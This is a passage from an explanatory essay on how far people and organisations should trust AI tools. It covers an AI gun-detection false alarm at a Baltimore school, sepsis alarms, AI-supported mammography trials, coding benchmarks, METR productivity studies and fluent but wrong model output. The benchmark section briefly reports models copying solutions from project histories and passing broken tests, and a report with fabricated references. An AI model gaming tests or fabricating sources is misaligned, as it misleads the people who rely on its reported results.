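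Within about two minutes, by 7.06, two of the district's safety managers and a police officer who worked with them had looked at the alert, correctly seen no threat and cancelled it. But the original alert had gone to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. One of them, the principal, opened the link in her text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation arrived as a separate text, and the inspector general found that a person zooming in on a phone could easily miss it.

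The principal tried to contact safety staff. At 7.17, 11 minutes after the cancellation, she reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, he called the local precinct. The first officers arrived at 7.23 in response to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". They pointed guns at the teenagers, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the lawsuit. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds.

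By the time the officers set out, the report no longer included the two most important facts: that the warning came from software and that three people had already rejected it. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers at the scene doubting the alert. They might have approached the boys differently if they had learned on the way that it had been cancelled. The inspector general warned that the schools lose control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

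The principal examined the image and tried to reach the people whose job was to assess it, so it would be unfair to say she trusted the software blindly. They did not answer, and many people facing a possible gun outside their school would have called the police. The procedure gave her an alarming picture and a way to call in armed officers, but relied on a text message to tell her that the danger was over.

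Sending an alert to more people also creates more chances for this mistake. If each of 15 recipients has a one in 1,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, they will make about 15 needless calls for every 1,000 cancelled alerts. A single message that updates on every phone when the alert is cancelled would remove most of that risk. A rule that police dispatchers ring the safety office before sending anyone would too, although in a real shooting that call would delay the police.

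### Omnilert's defence and later findings

Omnilert expressed regret but said that "the process functioned as intended", in a statement carried by AmmoLand's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Bag of Doritos for a Pistol*. The company blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the boy held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. It has a point, because no detector avoids every false alarm, and the human check reached the right verdict. But Omnilert's own reviewers had passed the image on, and the inspector general found that the design of the notifications could contribute to such a mistake. Omnilert promises in *Verification & Escalation* that a human will always verify a detection, but police came to Kenwood even with that safeguard in place.

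The inspector general reported in November 2025 that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the boy's hand as well as to the bag. The office found no racial bias, noting that the software looks for objects and does not consider race. The boy is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning does not quite settle the matter, because software can make more errors with some groups without using race as an input, as face recognition has done. To find out, someone would have to compare false alarm rates for pupils with different skin tones holding similar objects.

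Investigators could not confirm that principals had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody produced attendance records. They recommended that the district reconsider how many people get alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train people twice a year. The district agreed and retrained its administrators that month. On 7 November, police searched Parkville High, another school in the county, after a further false alarm, according to the AI Incident Database.

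Four of the Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. According to *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026), officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. The students want damages and an order barring the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

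Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a shooting in January 2025, when a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a 16-year-old girl. A survivor alleges that Omnilert's software was running but failed to detect the handgun, and that the company had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on lighting, distance and camera position. However accurate the software is, it can't detect a gun that is in a bag or out of the cameras' view. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that a school is free of guns, even though schools nearly always are.

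### How many alerts are real

The students allege in their lawsuit that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County were false. The inspector general reported that Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects therefore required a call.

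As Matthews points out, the other alerts were not all mistakes about harmless objects. Some involved replica guns or things that deserved a closer look. When the software flags a realistic toy gun, it has worked correctly, but the police may still consider the alert a false alarm. The figures also depend on the reviewers' judgement, since a real gun that they dismissed would count as a false alarm.

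Real guns are so rare that most alerts would be false even with good software, as with the weapon detector described at the start. The 90% score is also hard to interpret, because Omnilert has not published what it means. If the company calibrated it on images half of which showed guns, then at a school where only one in 1,000 of the objects examined is a gun, a 90% score would mean a less than 1% chance that the object is a gun. A principal can hardly be expected to work this out while looking for a gunman.

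### Alarm fatigue

When most alarms are false, people respond more slowly or stop responding, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. It usually begins with a reasonable inference. A nurse in Michigan would handle 35 alerts from Epic's new model for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. If the alerts were independent, a run of 20 would more likely than not include no cases of sepsis in that window. A manager who bought the model for its AUC of 0.82 and a nurse who thinks it is always wrong may both be accurately describing the evidence they have seen.

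If staff ignore half of the alerts at random, a model that flags 60% of sepsis cases lets them act early in at most 30% of cases. The old model could have done slightly better in the 2021 study if staff had never ignored its alerts.

As with police leads, an alert that is usually wrong can still be worth checking if staff have the time. If each alert took five minutes to check, a nurse would spend just under three hours on 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis, which killed 7% to 12% of the patients in the 2026 study. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, but Wong and colleagues found that this reduced the number of alerts without making them much more likely to be right.

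Alarm fatigue would be understandable in Baltimore County, where the district received thousands of alerts in about two years. If there were 5,000, spread evenly over 165 schools, each principal would get about 15 a year and wait more than six years for one that required the police. The principal at Kenwood still took her alert seriously, but she may not next time. The retraining after the incident might lead other principals to take alerts less seriously too, since it reminded them to leave alerts to the safety office. Leaving an alert to the office would be right if the alert had been cancelled, but dangerous if nobody there had seen it.

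Some organisations go further and switch the system off. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train a detector that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for weapons, but disabled it after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns, as TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports. Because the school had joined as a test site, it could at least learn from the false alarms before staff came to depend on the detector.

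Other buyers could do much the same by running a system silently, recording its alerts without sending them to anyone. Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases in four months. In one month of silent running, a hospital of that size could estimate the share of cases its alarm catches to within about five percentage points, and learn how many alerts its nurses would have to handle. Patients would get no warnings during the test, however. A school could count false alarms in the same way within weeks, but it would learn almost nothing about missed guns, because hardly any real ones would appear. To measure misses, it would have to stage tests by carrying replica weapons past its own cameras at different distances and in different light.

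## AI reading of mammograms

Researchers know far more about how AI affects breast screening than how it affects sepsis care or school security. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI and counted the cancers that appeared over the next two years. Smaller experiments show how radiologists respond to right and wrong advice from AI.

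Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every year or two. A radiologist looks for signs of cancer, and the programme recalls women with suspicious images for further tests. Screening finds cancer in only about five or six women in every 1,000, so nearly all the images a radiologist reads are normal. To miss fewer cancers, many programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every examination and colleagues meet to settle doubtful cases. Germany's programme requires two independent readers, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Several countries struggle to maintain double reading because they have too few breast radiologists.

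AI can enter this process in several ways:

- As a second reader, it replaces one of the two radiologists.
- As a sorter, it gives each examination a risk score, and the programme uses the score to decide how many radiologists will read it.
- As a detection aid, it marks suspicious areas on the image for the radiologist to check.

A radiologist can inspect a marked area and decide it is harmless, but she can't correct a sorting error so easily. If the software gives a cancer a low score, the programme never assigns a second radiologist, and the first may look less carefully because she knows the score. The trust involved in sorting is therefore largely the organisation's, because the programme decides how far to rely on low scores before anyone looks at the image.

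### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
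|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced ones gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

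The radiologists did not rate the same images without advice, so the gap between the columns does not measure the harm from wrong advice. For example, an inexperienced radiologist who would have rated 60% correctly alone would have gained about 20 percentage points on images with right suggestions and lost about 40 on images with wrong ones. The inexperienced radiologists also disagreed with a fifth of the right suggestions. If the averages apply to the 40 later mammograms, they rated about 62% of them correctly, but would have scored 70% by accepting every suggestion.

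The experiment also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system too much. A person who starts with no idea of an adviser's accuracy and sees ten right answers in a row can reasonably put the chance that the next is right at about 92%. The system's accuracy then fell to 70%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that a 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The review also cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

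AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a University of Nottingham study in which ten radiologists and other mammogram readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. When the tool marked a harmless area, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women, up from 21% when they read alone. Readers could examine a marked area and reject it, but they had no mark to examine when the tool missed a cancer.

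The aided reading always came second, so a general drift towards recalling fewer women could explain part of both changes. The researchers also chose many cases that the tool got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, and readers would meet such misses much less often in ordinary screening.

### Combining two opinions correctly

These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not that they give AI too much weight overall. Anyone who uses advice will sometimes do worse when it is wrong. To judge whether a radiologist gives AI the right weight, researchers need a benchmark for what she should believe after seeing its output.

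Bayes' rule supplies one. It starts from her own estimate, expressed as odds, and multiplies it by a likelihood ratio:

final odds = own odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the AI gives a particular output when the disease is present, divided by how often it gives that output when the disease is absent. The radiologist needs to know what the AI adds to what she has already seen, so both rates must come from patients whose images look the same to her.

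Suppose a radiologist estimates a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 0.25 (1 to 4), and the AI then flags the image. If the AI flags 60% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, regardless of what she sees in their images, the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying her initial odds by 6 gives 1.5, so she should now believe there is a 60% chance of disease.

But the AI may have reacted to the same shadow that worried her. Among patients with that shadow, it might flag 60% of those with cancer and 40% of those without. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.5, and her estimate should rise only to 27%. If she overlooks the overlap and still uses a ratio of 6, she will count the same shadow twice.

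### An experiment with chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) reports an experiment that used this benchmark with 227 radiologists. They estimated the chance of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Most of the analysis concerns two broad groups of abnormality.

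The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though it brought their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong but fell when its prediction was in the middle range, and the two effects cancelled out. Having the clinical history, which the AI was not given, did help them.

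Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio)

Both weights would be 1 for someone who followed Bayes' rule, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. The model that best fitted their answers also used a likelihood ratio that ignored the overlap between the AI's reading and their own. Applied to the invented example, this formula gives the following results:

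| | Correct estimate | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's flag is independent of what she saw | 60% | 32% |
| The AI reacted largely to the same shadow | 27% | 32% |

The radiologist does the same thing in both cases, but she relies on the AI much too little in the first and slightly too much in the second. She can also revise her opinion in the wrong direction. For example, the AI might give a patient a 30% chance of having a condition that 10% of patients have. This should reassure her if the AI usually gives a much higher figure to patients with images as suspicious as this one, but she may become more concerned because 30% is above 10%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that someone who ignored the overlap would revise their opinion in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings.

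This helps explain how over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same profession, and even in the same person. The form of the advice may also matter, since Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists received a category they could copy, while those in the X-ray experiment received a probability and had to work out how far to adjust their own estimates. The effect also varied between the X-ray radiologists. AI predictions improved average accuracy for 48% of them, although the group as a whole did not benefit. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment in which people gave AI recommendations too little weight.

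Open distrust does not seem to be the cause, since only 16% of Agarwal and colleagues' participants thought the AI was inaccurate. The participants had studied its output on 50 example patients, but they may not have learned how much its errors overlapped with their own. The benchmark is also uncertain. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five specialists, who could all be wrong about the same image.

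Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They accept that training might change this. Their advice could also depend on the task and on how the hospital presents the prediction. The Swedish mammography trial had a better result with radiologists who used AI.

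### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

The software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to read the image before turning on the AI's marks. They were also instructed to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. These rules set how much the radiologists should rely on the software at each stage, instead of leaving that to their own trust in it.

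*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one or within two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
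| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. The drop in readings follows almost directly from the design. If one reader checks nine in ten examinations and two readers check the rest, each woman needs 1.1 readings on average instead of 2.

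The result for interval cancers is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, but it does not establish a decrease. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group's rate must not be more than 20% higher than the standard group's. They estimated that it was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have 11 fewer, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

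The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in that group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Standard screening might have found some of the extra 65 at a later round. Others may be overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish between the two, because it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones.

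The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, and these were mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. There was no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round would suggest that the software had helped radiologists find cancers earlier.

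### What a trial of the whole procedure adds

A test of the software on old mammograms would have shown how well its scores separated cancers from healthy breasts, but not whether radiologists would dismiss correct marks, follow wrong ones or look less carefully at images with low scores. Any of these habits could affect the MASAI results, which measure the software and the radiologists together. In the X-ray experiment, an AI that outperformed most radiologists did not help them on average.

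MASAI does not show that the radiologists trusted the software to the right degree, because automation bias may have delayed some women's diagnoses while better detection helped a larger number. The trial also does not show whether the benefit came from the scores, the marks or the instruction to recall the riskiest women. Researchers would have to randomise those parts separately to find out.

For an organisation, a randomised trial is still a much better reason for trust than the makers' figures on which hospitals bought sepsis alarms. It lets a screening programme rely on a procedure without settling how much each radiologist trusts the software. But the evidence covers only the procedure that the researchers tested, and several of its features may not carry over:

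- The trial used one version of one product (Transpara 1.7.0) and mammography machines from one manufacturer. An update or a different machine could change the scores.
- Sixteen radiologists read the images, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience in screening. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice did the most harm to inexperienced readers.
- The comparison was with double reading. A country that already uses one radiologist per examination would not save the same amount of work.
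- The radiologists saw the marks only after reading the image. A clinic that displays them from the start is using a different procedure.

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening and that starting is "merely to integrate an AI software into existing IT systems". That may be true of the installation, but a region that installs the software and ignores the reading instructions can't assume it will get the trial's results.

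Studies of other procedures are mostly encouraging. In ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, cancer detection was 4% higher, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% higher. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each examination, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) combines these results with MASAI's but advises against using the average, because the studies addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, among 463,094 women in Germany's programme, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. The German study was not randomised, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

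### Loss of unaided skill

How much a radiologist should rely on AI depends partly on how well she reads images without it, and regular use of AI might weaken that ability. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on.

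Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall remained statistically significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

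There are strong objections to this explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Busier doctors may also have worked faster, but the study has no data on how long they spent examining each bowel. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to drop back by chance.

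The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, no more than they had found without AI before it was introduced, even though AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average in 20 randomised trials. A change in patients or workload would explain why detection was lower than expected both with and without AI. But a loss of skill could also lower both rates, because the software can't mark a polyp that the doctor never brings into the camera's view.

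Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have paid less attention on days without AI, which would be easier to reverse. Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, found no other study that directly measured unaided performance after routine use of AI. The concern is reasonable, but there is still little evidence for it, and it may not apply to mammograms, where the radiologist can see the whole image from the start.

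Budzyń and colleagues argue that if AI weakens unaided skill, colonoscopy trials could overstate its benefits. The same could apply to MASAI, in which the same 16 radiologists read both groups' mammograms, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If working with AI made them less careful without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the standard group. They might equally have learned from the AI's marks and become better at reading alone. Comparing the standard group's results with the same radiologists' results before the trial could help show which happened.

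A loss of skill would also change how much a radiologist should rely on the AI. Suppose the AI catches 80% of cancers and a radiologist catches 75%, their errors are unrelated, and the programme recalls a woman if either finds something. Together they miss 5% of cancers. If the radiologist's detection rate falls to 60%, together they miss 8%, and the radiologist alone would miss 40% instead of 25%. The radiologist then has better reason to follow the AI when they disagree, so relying on it more would be well calibrated, but it could also mean less practice in reading alone.

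In MASAI, the software failed to process 342 examinations, about 0.6% of those in the AI group, and these received standard double reading instead. A programme that had cut its staff to match the 44% reduction in readings could cope with occasional failures like these, but it might not have enough radiologists for a failure lasting several weeks.

Routine work would reveal a loss of skill only slowly, because a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year sees about 30 cancers that screening can find. Programmes could learn more by testing radiologists without AI on old mammograms with known outcomes, before adopting the software and once a year afterwards. A test set with 100 cancers would provide as much evidence about each radiologist in a few days as three years of ordinary screening, although people who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

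## Language-model assistants in offices and software teams

The Swedish mammography trial tested one version of one product and took several years to report its final results. Language models, which write text and computer code on request, change so quickly that the results of such a trial would mostly apply to software its users had already replaced. People who rely on them at work often judge the current model by an older one, or by outdated forecasts and test scores.

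### Forecasts that progress overtook

AI models in late 2026 can do much more than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. By September, models scored 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, up from 40% at the end of 2025. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054.

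The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he still forecast only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. One of his mistakes was to think of progress in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

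Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the research group Epoch AI was less critical of a set of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exact for FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%) but 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Those forecasts covered only about a year, so an error in the assumed growth rate had less time to compound. Todd adds that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. A manager can therefore badly underestimate what the models can do and still be right that they have changed her office very little.

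### Test scores as evidence of maturity

Software teams often looked at SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, as a measure of maturity. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model reads a description of a fault and changes the code. It succeeds if the program then passes tests the model has not seen.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests, for example, rejected any solution that did not use a function name the description never mentioned. A programmer who failed those 82 problems but solved the rest of the benchmark's 500 would score about 84%,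 and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

The models had seen some of the benchmark problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A buyer comparing two models could not tell how much of the difference in their scores came from flawed tests, which lowered scores, or from remembered answers, which raised them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole test. A model can pass them because some tests check so little that they accept an incomplete fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly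 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that results improved significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded its test set-up and raised the limits on how much text a model could process. The same model may do worse work in a company that connects it to less capable tools.

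Even a good test can fail to measure what a team needs. The research organisation METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers also rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had in fact accepted. After METR adjusted for this, they would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR does not present this as a limit on what models can do, because the models had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

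### Trust carried over to the next model

METR's results also show how experience with one model can mislead people about the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of 95 problems, compared with 30 for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the maintainers also found that more of its changes passed the tests without working properly. A team that relied on the tests alone would have let through more faulty changes after the upgrade.

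Another team might have switched from Claude Opus 4 to the newer GPT-5. The two passed almost the same number of problems (60 and 61), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. Reviewers who had learned to skim Opus 4's code would have trusted GPT-5's too much. Trust can also lag behind improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and a reviewer who kept looking for Opus 4's bad habits would have wasted some time.

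Suppose a user has checked 300 answers from an old model that was wrong 20% of the time, and 50 from a new one that is wrong 4% of the time. If she weighs all 350 equally, she will estimate the new model's error rate at about 18%. If the old model's rate was 4% and the new one's is 20%, she will estimate about 6%. She needs to start a new count whenever the model changes, but will have few answers to go on at first. An organisation can shorten this period by keeping a set of its own tasks with known answers and running every new version on them. OpenAI's experience is a good reason to keep those answers off the internet.

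### METR's productivity trials

Users can also be wrong about how much an assistant helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and the researchers allowed or barred AI on each one at random. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR started a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

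| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured, February to June 2025 | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |
| Measured in the second study, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured in the second study, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

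In the first trial, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer than others (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6). But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they could not compare the two times for the same task.

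Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which may be easy to mistake for speed.

The slowdown is a historical result, since the tools tested are now out of date. Even then, Becker and colleagues thought that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might benefit a lot. The trial is still useful as evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up at all, even after many hours with it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant objects to some interpretations of the trial but accepts that the result is a reason to be less confident in the feeling of being faster.

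The second study suggests a speed-up, although both intervals include zero. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) says AI probably helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

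A study will underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has 100 two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save her 25% of her time, but if she withholds 25 of the tasks on which it helps, the study will measure a saving of only 17%. Because they relied on AI, the developers had begun to withhold the tasks needed to test whether that reliance was justified.

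Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported that AI had made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate data display. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or had work that suited AI less. METR doubts some of the largest claims, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

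Epoch AI estimated how many hours' worth of work 41 contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex finished each working day. The share of days with at least 24 hours' worth of work rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. This suggests that AI helped, though Epoch notes that it did not compare the contributors with engineers who worked without AI.

### Why fluent text is a poor cue

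Most office users cannot run a program to test what an assistant tells them, so they judge the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, which researchers can use to measure its confidence, but users normally don't see them. In the main experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from three models and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

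Steyvers and colleagues scored the models' confidence and the readers' confidence with the AUC, the measure researchers used for the sepsis alarms. Here the AUC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. The models' confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The confidence of readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

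Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but a lower error rate does not by itself make the remaining errors easier to spot.

Longer explanations made readers more confident in the models' answers but no better at judging which answers were correct. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across the three models, people trusted answers most with a long explanation, less with a short one, and least when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Their AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People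 lowered their confidence when the text expressed doubt, so they can use that signal if it is accurate.

Fluent writing is reasonable evidence that a human writer knows the subject, because people who don't usually find it hard to write about it clearly and in detail. A language model can do so whether or not it has the facts right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a report's main claim is true, and then notices that the report is polished and detailed. If a person wrote it, and people write that well in 80% of cases when they are right and 30% when they are wrong, she should raise her estimate to 80%. If a model wrote it, and the model writes that well 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong, her estimate should stay at 60%. If she judges the model's report by her experience of people, her estimate will be 20 percentage points too high.

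Showing people the model's own confidence would only partly solve this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies in which that confidence typically separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to discard more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

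### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Many readers never check an answer's references, although references seem to be better evidence than good prose because they can be checked. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) describes research in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Their trust usually fell once they checked the references.

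In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book she had not written, on a subject outside her field. He found up to 20 errors, including references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

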